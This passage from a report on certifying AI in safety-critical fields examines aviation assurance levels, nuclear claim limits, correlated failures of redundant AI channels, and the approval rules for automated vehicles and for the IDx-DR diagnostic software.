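|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 | 30 million |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 | 300,000 |

The limits in the third column apply to the failure condition as a whole. Engineers compare them with the failure rates of the hardware, and software is assigned a level but no failure rate. Suppose two computers drive a pilot's displays, and the hardware of each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit for a catastrophe. Both computers run the same Level A program, which the calculation leaves out. If a design fault in that program blanked all the displays once in 10 million hours, the true rate would be 100 times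 the limit, but the calculation would still give 10⁻¹⁰.

Critics doubt that a level can substitute for a failure rate. The limit for a catastrophic failure is a hundred times stricter than the limit for a hazardous one, yet Level A adds only two objectives and 12 independent checks to Level B. The safety engineer John McDermid complained in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001) that there was little evidence linking stricter processes to safer software. Andy German reported in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) that checks on military aircraft software had found no clear difference in quality between Level A and Level B code.

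The best defence of the method is that airliners have relied on such software for decades, and accidents caused by code that departed from its requirements are very rare. The record is less reassuring about the requirements themselves. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down was doing what its designers had specified when it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major", which by itself would have put the software at level C.

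### Why learned components do not fit

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing guidance for learned components. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), lists the loss of requirements tracing described earlier among the gaps they want to fill.

An assessor also learns very little from the usual coverage tests. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. A neural network's program is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, so processing a single photograph may run every line. Its developers would then have full statement coverage after one test but know almost nothing about how the network handles the next photograph.

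### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA wants developers to add a process called learning assurance. In outline, it works like this:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the component has to work, and derive requirements for its data and performance.
2. They collect data and check that the data are complete and representative of those conditions.
3. They train the model and verify it on data that they did not use in training.
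4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.
5. An independent check goes over the data and the results of training.

The operating domain serves much of the purpose that traceability serves for ordinary software. An engineer who can't trace an output to a requirement can still show that it arose in conditions the tests covered. The coverage methods described earlier therefore become part of the case for approval. EASA (2026) advised other aviation authorities to ask whether an applicant's evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

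EASA also sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user. At Level 1 it assists people, at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the DALs. A Level 1 system could still contribute to a catastrophe if a pilot has no time to check its advice.

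Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that EASA's proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's role may be. Systems also may not keep learning in service. Developers must retrain them on the ground and put each new version through a controlled change process. This ensures that any version in flight has been tested, but it does not make the old version's record apply to the new one.

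None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its last planned concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

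### What the MLEAP project found

In its framework, EASA asks developers to show that a model will generalise, meaning that it will do as well on new data as on the data they had, and that it is robust, meaning that it copes with disturbed or unusual inputs. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried out methods for showing both in EASA's *MLEAP*, a two-year research project that ended in May 2024. They used three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and collision avoidance using the ACAS Xu networks.

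One way to predict how well a model will generalise is to calculate a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse its error rate can be on new data than on its training data. The simplest textbook version is

gap ≤ √[(ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

Here *n* is the number of independent training examples, *N* is the number of different models that training could have produced, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For a network with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, *N* is 2 to the power of 416,000. With 50 million examples and *δ* = 0.05, the gap is at most 5.4 percentage points. For a network with a million parameters and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 1,050 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

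The MLEAP team compared several published bounds and found a similar pattern. Some gave precise results for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Even the useful result in the example is far too loose for a safety target, and it limits only the average error on data of the same kind. For the damage-detection task, where the goal was 95 per cent accuracy, the team noted that an assessor also needs to know how the other 5 per cent of cases are distributed. The system may still be useful if those cases are mostly faint scratches, but not if they include most lightning strikes.

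The team identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but no tool they tried could isolate even some of them. All the methods needed expert interpretation, and the experiments with numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results.

For robustness, formal methods could mostly verify only local properties, such as stable behaviour around one chosen input. Statistical tests cover more of the domain, but only by sampling, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. The team recommended combining the methods, which is sensible but still doesn't produce a failure rate for conditions that neither the samples nor the local proofs cover.

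### A limit at Level C

The SAE and EUROCAE draft, ARP6983/ED-324, deals with the remaining uncertainty by limiting its scope. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for anything stricter than Level C, and it covers only supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service. The two organizations presented these limits as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

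The limit roughly confines AI to uses where a trial could check the target. The zero-failure bound in the table for a major failure condition is 300,000 hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying nine hours a day could complete that trial in 11 months, if the software did not change and someone noticed every failure. For a hazardous condition, the same fleet would need about 90 years.

According to the draft, a deployed model is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It also describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model makes no more errors than someone has agreed to accept. Aviation does not judge ordinary software by a failure rate, but under this definition it would judge learned software by one.

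A Level C item can still support a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Aviation's guidelines for whole systems allow this if an independent Level A item also performs the function. For example, a neural network could look for a runway while a conventional system kept the aircraft from descending too low. The conventional system would have to prevent the catastrophe even when the network was wrong.

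SAE and EUROCAE had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

### The US approach

The FAA agrees that existing methods are not enough, and its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But the FAA has preferred to work from individual applications, using existing regulation as far as possible. FAA (2024) lists an incremental approach among its principles, along with a "safety continuum", under which higher stakes require stricter evidence. An applicant can therefore start with a modest use, and the FAA can apply what it learns to the next one. The disadvantage is that a developer with a more ambitious system has less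 guidance.

US researchers are already studying assurance at levels stricter than Level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) tries out an argument at the strictest level for an AI system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Its method, called Overarching Properties, replaces a long list of objectives with three broad claims. These are that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else it contains does no unacceptable harm. For a neural network, the third claim is probably the hardest to support, because nobody can list everything the network has learned.

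### Claim limits in nuclear power

In its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits how low a probability of failure on demand anyone may claim for a system with redundant parts, because one cause could disable all of them. ONR judges one failure in 100,000 demands to be the best figure anyone could reasonably support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. European nuclear regulators, in their common position on licensing safety-critical software, urge extreme caution about any claim better than one in 10,000 for a single software-based system.

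These are limits on what the evidence can support, not estimates of how often systems fail. A program might fail only once in 10 million demands, but its owner may assume only the permitted figure. The figure for software is also close to what testing can show. Supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands requires 30,000 demands without a failure, which would take 104 days on one test rig at five minutes each.

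ONR wants two separate lines of evidence for safety software. The first is "production excellence", which means good design practice, quality management and thorough testing by the supplier. The second comes from people independent of the supplier, who check the finished software and assess the test programme. They can analyse conventional code for errors, but they can learn much less from reading a neural network's weights, so they would have to rely more on tests.

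If the plant needs more reliable protection than the claim limit allows, its designers must add another system. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years and must not cause a serious accident more than once in 10 million years. The protection must then fail no more than once in a million demands. A computer system with a claim limit of one failure in 10,000 demands therefore needs a backup that fails no more than once in 100 demands and does not fail for the same reasons.

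British reactors have such backups. Sizewell B has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one built from magnetic logic, with no software. During the UK's review of the EPR, the design now under construction at Hinkley Point, the designers added a non-computerised safety system.

ONR and its Canadian and US counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. The paper starts from existing nuclear practice and sets no separate reliability limit for AI. But a protection system that learned its behaviour from data would be complex and novel, so under ONR's principles its limit might well be closer to one in 1,000.

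### Why two AI channels at 10⁻⁴ do not make 10⁻⁸

A designer might prefer to add a second AI channel, trained by another team on different data. The two channels may still fail on the same demands, as in the earlier example of two sensing systems in fog. If each channel fails on one demand in 10,000, the probability that both fail on the same demand is one in 100 million only if their failures are independent.

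Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why in a 1985 paper on separately written programs. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones, and its average over all inputs is the ordinary failure probability, *p*. Two teams that work separately both fail on input *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

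chance that both fail = *p*² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together with probability greater than *p*², even if the teams never communicate.

Suppose two AI channels read a reactor's instruments to detect coolant leaks. One leak in 1,000 develops slowly and is hard to recognise. Each channel misses one slow leak in ten and catches all other leaks, so it misses one leak in 10,000 overall. Both channels miss the same leak with probability 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. This is 1,000 times the one in 100 million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates, and the second channel has improved the system only tenfold.

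In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, all to the same specification. The researchers ran every version on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and on average a version failed about 700 times. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on roughly 130 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

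The experiment also shows that a second version helps. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts, an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, some 50 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been nearly 2,000 times. The programmers were students. Professionals might have made fewer mistakes, but the argument about hard inputs applies to them too.

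There is similar evidence for AI. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On those questions, a safety system that raised an alarm whenever two models disagreed would have missed most of the cases in which both were wrong. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

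### A backup that works on a different principle

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the analysis in 1989 to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, and

chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂

If inputs that are hard for one method are no harder than usual for the other, the covariance is zero, and multiplying the two failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail. If those inputs are easier than usual for the other method, the covariance is negative, and both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The designer should therefore look for a backup whose hard inputs differ from those of the first method.

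In the coolant example, this could be a switch that shuts the reactor down when the pressure falls below a fixed level. Suppose it sticks once in 1,000 demands, however the leak develops. It fails ten times as often as an AI channel, but the switch and one AI channel fail together only once in 10 million demands, a hundredth as often as two AI channels.

The switch must be independent, though. If slow leaks also tended to keep the pressure above the trip level for too long, and the switch failed on one slow leak in 20, the pair would fail on one demand in 200,000, only half as often as two AI channels would. A shared power supply or a maintenance mistake could also disable both. An assessor can look for shared causes of failure much more easily in a pressure switch than in a second neural network, because a switch has few parts and engineers can list the ways it fails. This is the main reason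 to ask for a backup that is simple as well as different.

### What the restrictions cost

These rules leave AI mostly in supporting roles. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists European uses such as spotting other aircraft, inspecting aircraft for damage and finding debris on runways. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that the first approval might be for a system that warns pilots they are about to run off the end of a runway. More independent systems may be a long way off. A flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035, though this is a secondhand account.

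Limiting an AI system to giving advice lowers the risk only if people catch its mistakes. Suppose a system gives dangerously wrong advice once in 100,000 hours. To limit the resulting catastrophes to one in a billion hours, pilots would have to catch 9,999 of every 10,000 wrong answers. Few people could do that after years of good advice. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that users may trust a system too much or too little.

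The restrictions may also keep out systems that would save lives. An AI warning system that missed half of all runway overruns would still be valuable if it prevented the other half and its false alarms did little harm. In traditional certification, regulators examine what happens when a system fails and give little weight to the accidents it prevents. Claim limits have a similar effect in nuclear power. If an owner may claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, making the software ten times more reliable than that does not strengthen the safety case.

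EASA may relax its rules slightly. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the June draft, a system with a demonstrated "net safety benefit" could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The concession would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. Developers could also gather evidence in "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights to collect data.

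Shadow operation would quickly show how often an overrun warning gives false alarms, but measuring how many accidents it prevents would take much longer. If an overrun happens once in two million landings (an illustrative figure), 100 aircraft making five landings a day would have about one every 11 years. The developers would have to count near-overruns instead, and argue that a system that recognises those would also recognise actual overruns.

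## Deciding on approval of automated road vehicles

Aviation and nuclear regulators can keep AI out of the most dangerous functions or require a simple backup. Road regulators are less able to do either, because the dangerous function is the driving itself and a simple device such as a pressure switch cannot recognise a child. Most ask manufacturers for a reasoned argument that the car is safe, but they differ in who checks the argument and whether anyone checks it before the car is on the road.

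### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum of governments adopted identical rules for self-driving vehicles under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which lets a manufacturer with approval in one member country sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the US, Canada and China. Members of the 1998 agreement do not recognise each other's approvals, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

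Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) do so.

The approval process has five main parts:

1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system, meaning its procedures for managing safety from design to retirement. Independent auditors check it periodically.
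2. It defines the ODD and writes a safety case for driving within it.
3. It supports the safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.
4. The authority's assessors review the case and can run tests of their own.
5. Once the vehicle is in use, the manufacturer monitors it and reports safety problems to the authority.

Sidley quotes this clause from the January draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this allows no failures. But the safety case only has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable compared with that of the competent and careful human driver described earlier.

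Simulation must meet credibility requirements before it counts as evidence. Two weeks before the vote, regulators proposed a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. For example, if nobody has compared a simulator with track runs in heavy rain, the assessor should be able to see that in the file and ask for wet track tests.

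### What an assessor may accept as enough

Paragraph 7.3.2.14 of Regulation 185 bears most directly on edge cases. It requires manufacturers to explain how they chose scenarios to cover "the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions that the ADS will encounter" (as worded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*). A condition can be both rare and foreseeable, so the clause covers fog, closed lanes and stopped school buses, but not conditions that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

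Which conditions count as foreseeable changes with experience. Few engineers may have thought about rolling roadblocks in 2020, but after the Waymo recalls no manufacturer could plausibly call them unforeseeable. For conditions that remain unforeseen, the rules rely on general duties, none of which sets a maximum failure rate. The car must reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid and be able to stop safely when it cannot continue, and the manufacturer must learn from what happens in use.

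GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises regulators' spring 2026 proposals for guidance on how much evidence is enough. Assessors could judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, scenario types and compliance with traffic rules, though according to a footnote none of these is enough on its own. In tests of how the car falls back to a safe state, manufacturers would justify the number of scenarios they chose, but the European Commission's revised text no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing a sample size. One manufacturer could therefore run 500 scenarios and another 50,000, and both could satisfy an assessor.

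Assessors would choose their own tests based on the claims in the safety case, and could run them inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. These tests are better at exposing exaggerated claims than rare faults. An assessor who runs 30 randomly chosen scenarios has a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure if the car fails in one scenario in ten, but only a 26 per cent chance if it fails in one in 100.

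Another proposal would require the manufacturer to find the cause of any collision during testing and, if the driving system contributed, to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. Failure to do so would give an assessor a firmer reason to withhold approval than a missing test would.

The guidance adds no new obligations. UNECE records a proposal to state that the guidance's examples are not compulsory and that assessors should judge each safety case on its merits. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, the more lenient authority's approval would then be valid in every member country that applies the regulation.

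The rules also have gaps. In papers from autumn 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, the UK pointed out that some requirements have no instructions for assessing them. Japan raised the problem that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause in end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. The first version of the rules did not address remote assistance, although a remote assistant's wrong answer led to the Austin school-bus violation of January 2026.

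### How ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera that works as designed. Its division of scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous gives four groups, which engineers treat differently:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Keep checking after changes | Repair, restrict the ODD, or show that the risk is low enough |
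| Unknown | No specific action possible | Search for them, and estimate how much risk remains |

Engineers try to reduce both known and unknown hazards. They can search for unknown hazards, then remove the ones they find by repairing the system or narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). Before release, they test each known hazardous scenario and consider how often it arises. To assess the unknown hazards, they run the car in varied, realistic conditions, on the road or in simulation, and count every hazardous event, including kinds nobody had listed.

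The standard distinguishes an acceptance criterion, the risk people will tolerate, from a validation target, the evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion. An annex describes how to derive the target from the criterion, allowing for the fact that most hazardous behaviour hurts nobody. Suppose a car sometimes brakes for no reason, and the tolerable rate of serious injuries from this is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Another car is close behind in one case in ten, its driver fails to stop in one in ten of those cases, and one in ten of the resulting crashes causes serious injury. The car can therefore brake for no reason once in 10,000 hours and still meet the criterion. The zero-failure bound then requires 30,000 hours of testing instead of 30 million.

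The thousandfold saving depends on three probabilities that come from experience with a familiar hazard, and nobody has that experience with an unknown one. The same calculation would have made Cruise's rule of pulling out of traffic look safe unless somebody had considered that a pedestrian might be trapped under the car.

Some regulators hoped that testing known scenarios would also provide assurance about unknown ones. In *Certification of AVs*, Balcombe (2020) presented the argument that with sufficient coverage "it can be expected that the system would react effectively" in the remaining scenarios. This is reasonable where an unknown scenario needs a response that the tests exercised, such as braking for an obstacle, but it fails in cases like the Cruise crash. An assessor therefore needs to ask why success in the tested scenarios should carry over to unknown ones.

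After reviewing the evidence, engineers following ISO 21448 recommend accepting, conditionally accepting, or rejecting the release. Under the standard, they should also keep looking for new hazards once the vehicles are in use. The argument for release is therefore that the set of unknown hazards is probably small enough, though some may remain.

### What UL 4600 asks of a safety case

UL 4600 is a US standard first published in 2020, and Philip Koopman led the original draft. It requires a safety case that supports every claim with an argument and evidence, and an independent assessor to check the safety case. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test.

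Much of the standard is a list of topics that the case must address or justify leaving out, along with common mistakes. The list includes people who behave unpredictably, gaps in the training data, maintenance and the car's behaviour after a crash. It helps most with conditions that a developer forgot but somebody else has already encountered.

To address conditions that nobody has thought of, UL 4600 requires developers to measure whether the claims in a safety case remain true in use. If a safety case includes the claim that the car always waits for a school bus with its stop arm out, a single violation contradicts it, even if nobody gets hurt and the crash rate stays low. The developer then has to correct the car or the argument. This makes a safety case easier to prove wrong than a general assurance that the car is safe, but the developer still gets the evidence after a car has failed.

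### The European Union's procedure

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route or while parking. It defines "critical scenarios" partly in terms of edge cases ("unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence"). But the vehicle has to handle only "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. A mattress falling off a lorry is unexpected on a given day but still foreseeable. A condition that no engineer had imagined would also fit the definition, but it is unclear whether the vehicle would have to handle it.

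For some situations, the regulation gives exact limits. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision when the time left before impact is at least

*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

Here *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle and *β* is the car's maximum braking, usually 6 metres per second squared. The car starts braking after *ρ* = 0.1 seconds and takes another *τ* = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. If the other vehicle leaves less time, the regulation accepts that a collision may be unavoidable.

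The car must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, if the car is going no faster than 60 km/h. A pedestrian speed of 5 km/h is about 1.4 metres a second, slower than the walking speed in IEEE's list. If the pedestrian is hidden from view, the car only has to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h, so it could meet these limits and still hit a child who runs out from behind a van.

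The EU's rules require manufacturers to generate further scenarios themselves. These must include failures of any remote support the car depends on, a problem that the UN group left for later. Manufacturers should also test values beyond those already recorded in databases.

The manufacturer has to show that the car will not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. It therefore cannot offset a dangerous weakness at school crossings with an excellent record on motorways. This requirement would be almost impossible to meet by statistics alone. Even a car ten times safer than required in each of ten scenarios would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing the zero-failure test in all of them. The assessor therefore has to rely on engineering arguments for many scenarios.

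The authority checks those arguments through targeted spot checks and tests. If it is satisfied, the remaining risk "is deemed to be acceptable" for putting the vehicle type into service. It can therefore refuse approval when evidence about a foreseeable rare condition is missing. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. This legal responsibility covers conditions that neither side thought of, but people on the road are still physically at risk from them.

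The EU has limited that risk through its small-series scheme, under which manufacturers may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to lifting this limit for automated parking, with extra requirements. A parking system may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or objects in its path, not just those that leave it a minimum time to react. At 30 km/h, a car with the braking figures above can stop in about 8 metres, so this strict duty is realistic. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and tests include placing a small object around bends and at the top and bottom of ramps. An assessor can ask for much stronger evidence when the ODD is a car park than when it is a city.

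### Self-certification in the United States

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. It can investigate later and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive, although states can require permits, as California does.

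The burden of proof for a rare condition falls on the manufacturer in Europe and on the regulator in the US. A European manufacturer with no evidence about closed motorway lanes may have to produce some before it gets approval. In the US, a manufacturer can put the car on the road unless a state objects, and NHTSA then has to find evidence of a defect, as it did with the school buses.

Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that adopting safety cases without independent review would risk turning them into "unreviewed self-attestations". It also asked for reports on miles driven, whether a car was outside its operational design domain, and whether remote staff were involved. These details would help an assessor tell a rare fault from one that has had few chances to appear.

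A serious argument for the US system is that Waymo's cars appear to have prevented many injuries while building up a safety record that a prior-approval system might have required before allowing them on the road. Such a system might also have missed the school-bus fault, which came with a later release. But the argument depends on how the first cars turned out, and a company with worse software could have started under the same federal rules.

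The UN regulations are unlikely to change this. US federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to avoid unreasonable risk does not meet that requirement. Sidley considers the US almost certain not to copy the UN text into its own rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft explains that each country decides how much of it to adopt. NHTSA is now consulting on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance.

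### The United Kingdom's safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a scheme under which a vehicle must be authorised before it may drive itself on British roads. The vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A car that often passed stopped buses illegally but hurt no one could therefore fail the legal test even if it met the safety test.

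The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably safe" to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must prepare after consultation and lay before Parliament. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The company seeking authorisation has to make the case for it, and becomes responsible for how the car drives itself. A person in the car who can take over is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drove. The company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information, so it has a strong reason to disclose a rare failure it has found, but less reason to look for one. Unless the principles or the authorisation rules specify how much a company must search, an assessor will have to decide whether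 a company with no evidence about a condition looked hard enough.

### Eriksson's critique of European approval

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses Regulation 2022/1426 as a response to systems that regulators cannot fully inspect. He identifies three changes from traditional approval. The operational design domain limits where the car may drive, scenario tests assess the behaviour of the whole system instead of its components, and monitoring continues the testing on the road. He concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the car reaches the market, and that the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

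Suppose an unlisted condition causes one death per 5 million hours, twice the EU's indicative rate for all deaths. A manufacturer that tested 100 cars for ten hours a day would have only a 7 per cent chance of seeing such a death in a year. If it then registered 1,500 cars and customers drove them for the same hours, the chance of at least one death in the first year would be 67 per cent. The manufacturer would probably discover the fault only after approval, when someone died.

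Regulators do not claim that their tests remove all uncertainty. The European Commission requires safety documentation from manufacturers as well as performance tests, citing the complexity of automated driving systems. A Japanese official told the UN forum that its new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This is sensible because developers would know exactly what to train for if the tests were a fixed list, and the list would include only conditions that regulators had already thought of.

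Manufacturers also want common rules. Their international association, OICA, welcomed the UN texts because they work with both prior approval and self-certification. *UN automated driving regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the texts as technology-neutral and intended to support innovation. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party, told AFP that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety".

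These reasons are a reply to the charge that regulators have simply been careless, but they do not refute Eriksson's conclusion. Regulators cannot remove the uncertainty before the vehicles are used, because only use can supply the evidence, and waiting would leave people exposed to the risks of human driving. Regulators can choose how many people face the remaining risk and how strong the evidence must be before that number grows. The limit of 1,500 registrations was one such choice. Eriksson's description of the public as experimental subjects is most convincing when a fleet expands faster than anyone can learn from it, or when the people at risk cannot see the evidence.

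### The dispute over Tesla's approval

Tesla's European approval raised both concerns in 2026, although the new UN rules do not cover its system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The Netherlands had approved it by the end of April.

The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected to extending that approval across the EU. It warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's decision. In June it wrote to EU transport ministers, arguing that a crash in the US had exposed a gap in European oversight.

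In November 2025, Tesla said that some European rules were outdated and that changing its system to fit them would make it unsafe or unusable in many situations. It planned to show compliance with the UN rules on driver assistance where it could, and to seek exemptions for the rest under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. That article requires a manufacturer to show that a new technology is at least as safe as the rules it departs from require. The committee that votes on these exemptions consists of officials from the member states, whose governments are accountable to voters. The vote adds a check, since an ordinary EU approval by one national authority is valid in every member state without one.

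The critics have a stronger point about evidence. A vote by 27 governments adds little if they all rely on the same test results and outside researchers cannot examine them. Suppose a manufacturer reported a million kilometres of European testing without a death. The zero-failure bound would be three deaths per million kilometres, hundreds of times the rate for ordinary European traffic. Approval would have to rest on other evidence, especially about how well drivers supervise the system.

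Under the UN rules on driver assistance, as the European Commission reproduces them, the burden of a rare failure falls on the driver. The rules accept that a system may not follow every traffic rule in every country, because the driver's continued involvement should make up for this. They also warn that drivers may rely on the system too much, and that this becomes more likely as the system improves.

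Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 kilometres, and the driver fails to correct one mistake in 1,000. An uncorrected mistake then happens once in a million kilometres. If a better version makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 kilometres, but drivers relax and miss one in 100, the rate of uncorrected mistakes is the same. An assessor would have to measure how drivers respond after months of uneventful use, which a short trial with alert test drivers cannot show.

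## Judging conformity under medical-device law and the EU AI Act

Aviation and nuclear regulators give little credit for the accidents a system prevents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, weighs a device's benefits against its risks, so it can approve software that regularly makes mistakes if patients are better off with it. The FDA also limits each device to specific uses, so some rare conditions play no part in its decision.

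### Intended use as an operating domain

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can blind people with diabetes. Abràmoff and Lavin's *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, limits the software's intended use to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The photographs must be sharp, in colour and from one model of camera. Clinics must not use the software to look for any other disease, such as glaucoma.

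These limits work like a car's operational design domain, with the patient, the camera and the image quality as parameters. The software also has a simple runtime monitor, which rejects poor photographs. In the trial, it gave no result for 38 patients because of poor photographs. Ten of them had the disease, about the same share as among the other patients, so a rejected photograph does not indicate a healthy eye. The FDA tells clinics to retest such patients at once or send them to an eye specialist.

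The software cannot determine from a photograph whether a doctor has already diagnosed retinopathy, so the clinic has to check. US doctors may also legally use a device outside its intended use. The limit therefore restricts the manufacturer's claims more than it restricts clinical practice.

### What a trial of 900 patients could show

The manufacturer enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The people operating the cameras had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Specialists then graded separate, more detailed images without seeing the software's answers. The comparison covered 819 patients:

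| Patients | Number | Correct results | Share correct | 95% interval | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 198 | 173 | 87.4% | 81.9–92.9% | 85.0% |
| Without the disease | 621 | 556 | 89.5% | 86.9–93.1% | 82.5% |
| With swelling at the centre of the retina | 19 | 16 | 84% | 62–94% | none |

The software missed one diseased patient in eight. It caught more than the required 85 per cent, but software that catches exactly 85 per cent would do at least this well in about one trial in five. For the swelling, which affected one patient in 43, the interval is already 32 percentage points wide.

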